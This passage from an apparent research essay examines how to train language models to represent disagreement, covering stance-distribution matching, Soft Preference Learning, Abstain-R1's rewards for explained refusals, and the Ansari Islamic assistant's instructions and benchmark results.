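Here *q*(*s*) is the target share for view *s*, and *M*(*s*) is the highest reward for any reply giving that view. If *q*(*s*) is above zero, the limit is too, though it can be very small if the reward gap or η is large. Without the penalty, a view with a lower reward disappears.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) propose the second method, Soft Preference Learning, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They point out that the usual KL penalty keeps replies both plausible under the starting model and varied. They weight these two effects separately, so a developer can increase variety without also holding the model closer to its starting point.

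The analysis concerns training on human preferences. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer one answer and 20% another, and the starting model gives both equally often. With a typical penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal trained model gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time, because training raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power. With a variety weight of 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

The next table shows the results of applying both methods to the earlier dispute over whether the daughter must stay with her father. The starting model gives the majority view 60% of the time, the grader uses the ternary reward, and β is 10. Stance-distribution matching uses a 60/40 target with η = 1, and Soft Preference Learning uses a variety weight of 1.

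| Method | Minority share if 60% of references give the majority view | Minority share if all references do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL penalty | 1.2% | almost 0% |
| Stance-distribution matching | 32% | 10% |
| Soft Preference Learning | 39% | 12% |

Both methods help, but neither fully corrects a one-sided reference. Soft Preference Learning can also make errors more common. Suppose 5% of the starting model's replies rely on an invented saying of Confucius, and the grader scores them −1. If references split 60/40 and each kind of reply counts as one answer, the ideal model with a variety weight of 1 produces these replies about 13% of the time. Stance-distribution matching would almost eliminate them, because it treats an invented saying in favour of staying as a poor reply within the "must stay" view.

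Slocum and colleagues found that quality falls as variety increases and that a middle setting worked best, so they do not recommend full proportionality in practice. They also note that annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their training sets, and that much of this disagreement was probably random noise. A method that preserves disagreement whatever its cause will preserve this noise too. Their main tests covered chat, mathematics and the calibration of multiple-choice answers. On hard school mathematics problems, their method beat ordinary preference training by 10% when the model had 128 attempts, but ordinary training did best on easy and medium problems.

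The test of stance-distribution matching was preliminary, with two training runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target for another value. The questions came from the same collection of everyday decisions as the paper's other experiments, but had no answer options.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded value | Competition or care | Enjoyment or restraint |
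| Share choosing the rewarded side | 43% → 97% | 82% → 91% |
| Value with a target | Deference or an equal voice | Individual or group |
| Mismatch with the target | 0.58 → 0.24 | 1.12 → 0.67 |

In both runs, the targeted value moved closer to its target while the untargeted one collapsed towards the rewarded side. The second run improved mainly because neutral replies fell from 24% to 14%. The same language model judged replies during training and in the final test, so some of the improvement could reflect that model's particular judgments. The reward came from a model trained on preferences, not from a factuality grader.

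The runs also used a looser target than the theory does. Estimating the mix of views for each question would take many samples, so the team pooled replies across all questions that involved the value. A model can meet a pooled target by taking one side on some questions and the other on the rest. It could say "not prescribed" every time someone asks about the absent funeral prayer, as long as its replies to other questions balance this out.

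### One view per reply or several

Both methods vary the view between replies, so a model could give each side's ruling on the funeral prayer equally often, as the target requires, while each user still saw only one ruling, stated as fact.

Reporting several views in one reply solves this problem, but stance-distribution matching, as tested, discourages it. The judge placed replies on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that a reply gave both sides real weight, and both target distributions assigned 4 zero probability. Replies that only described when each side applies counted as malformed, as did refusals, and malformed replies received a lower reward than any usable reply. The penalty could therefore reduce blanket refusals but also train models not to give the accounts of disagreement that users most need.

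The mathematics also allows a developer to sort replies by form instead of by side, and to set a target in which nearly all replies to contested questions state the positions and who holds them. The grader would still have to check that the attributions are correct, because the target controls only how often each form appears. Nobody appears to have tested such a target.

Giving different views in different replies is more useful when a user asks for one piece of advice or one essay, because a list of every view would not answer the request. Even then, a reply can identify whose view it presents.

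### Rewarding an explanation after a refusal

A reward can also discourage bare refusals by giving more credit to those that explain themselves. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and then identify what was missing. For example, a mathematics problem might ask for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. Apart from a point for the correct format, the rewards were:

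| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" alone or with a wrong explanation | −1 | +0.3 |
| "I don't know" with a correct explanation | −1 | +1 |

A separate language model, also with 3 billion parameters, compared each explanation with a reference explanation. About 30% of the questions used in reinforcement learning were unanswerable.

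On the main test, the model's refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and refusals with a correct explanation rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, while mistaken refusals rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%.

Much of the model's ability to explain why a question was unanswerable came from supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Without that fine-tuning, only 8.5% of replies to unanswerable questions contained a correct explanation. With it, but with no specific reward for explanations, 50.2% did. This fits the earlier point that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a reply the model never samples. A developer using attribution grading would probably also need to start by fine-tuning the model on example replies that report disagreement.

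If applied unchanged to the funeral prayer, this reward would teach the model the odd habit of saying "I don't know" and then explaining what it knows. The reference explanation could be a list of the four schools' rulings, so "I don't know" followed by an accurate list would earn +1, while the same list without "I don't know" would earn 0.

The fine-tuning data, which includes ethics questions alongside mathematics and medicine, has a similar problem. Liang and colleagues define an unanswerable question as a clear question that lacks a uniquely solvable or reliably inferable answer. A moral dilemma like the daughter's can fit that definition even when no information is missing, so an explanation of "what is missing" would misdescribe the dispute.

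The reward could be adapted by replacing "I don't know" with a statement that the question has no single agreed answer. That statement, such as "scholars disagree", would earn 0.3 on its own, and the reply would earn up to 0.7 more in proportion to the share of positions it attributes correctly. A reply correctly attributing the positions of three of four schools would earn 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.825. If a question lacks necessary information, as when a user wants a ruling to follow but hasn't named a school, the reference could also require the model to ask which school the user follows.

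The 0.3 reward could encourage a model to say "scholars disagree" about everything, so training also needs to penalize claims of disagreement on settled questions. A result from *Abstain-R1* suggests that this could work. Mistaken refusals were 36.2% without a −1 penalty for refusing answerable questions and 20.4% with it. Whether a penalty for false claims of disagreement would be as effective is untested.

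### Ansari's retrieval and instructions

A developer can also leave the model's training alone and change how people use it. Ansari is an Islamic assistant that searches the Qur'an, hadith collections, an encyclopedia of Islamic law (about 18,000 pages) and an encyclopedia of Qur'anic commentary. Kadous and colleagues, who run the project, built it on commercial models and have switched between them several times. The model can search up to ten times before it answers each question.

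A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, contains the policy on disagreement. It tells the model to:

- present the main positions objectively
- put consensus first where it exists
- avoid promoting minority opinions as mainstream
- not declare one legitimate position definitively correct
- attribute a statement to a scholar only with specific evidence

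The project publishes the prompt, so anyone who objects to the policy can read it. A reference list inside a company's training data is much harder to inspect. The rule against promoting minority opinions could still lead a model to leave them out, since that is an easy way to comply.

By March 2026 Ansari had handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages, and about 84% of the users who gave a verdict were satisfied. A review of 1,914 pieces of feedback classed 85.5% as positive, 11.8% as negative and 2.7% as serious, but it counted only 28 pieces as serious, which is 1.5%. The most common complaints were that Ansari got stuck in loops, gave incorrect information or didn't answer the question.

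These figures are weak evidence of how well Ansari reports disagreement. Users choose whether to leave feedback, and someone who receives a confident Hanafi ruling may not know that another view is missing. Kadous and colleagues also did not compare conversations with and without the rules on disagreement.

Ansari had mixed results on *IslamicLegalBench*, an outside benchmark whose creators ran the test themselves. It answered 64.5% of questions correctly and abstained on only 0.4%, so it does not avoid religious law as a subject. It challenged false premises 96.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5. However, 21.4% of its answers contained hallucinations, even with retrieval.

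On the public leaderboard for *IslamicMMLU*, Ansari leaned towards the Shafi'i school despite its instructions. The test takes only single-letter answers, so it can show which school Ansari defaults to but not how it answers in conversation. On the law questions that have one correct answer, Ansari scored 87.2%, slightly below the 89.1% that Gemini 3 Flash scored without Ansari's tools.

In a sample of 10,000 conversations with Ansari, users asked about practice, such as anaesthesia during a fast or food on a shared platter, roughly as often as they asked about understanding Islam. Refusing to choose between schools respects the disagreement but can leave a user who wants to know what to do without a ruling to follow. The assistant could ask which school the user follows, give that school's ruling first and mention in a sentence that other schools differ.
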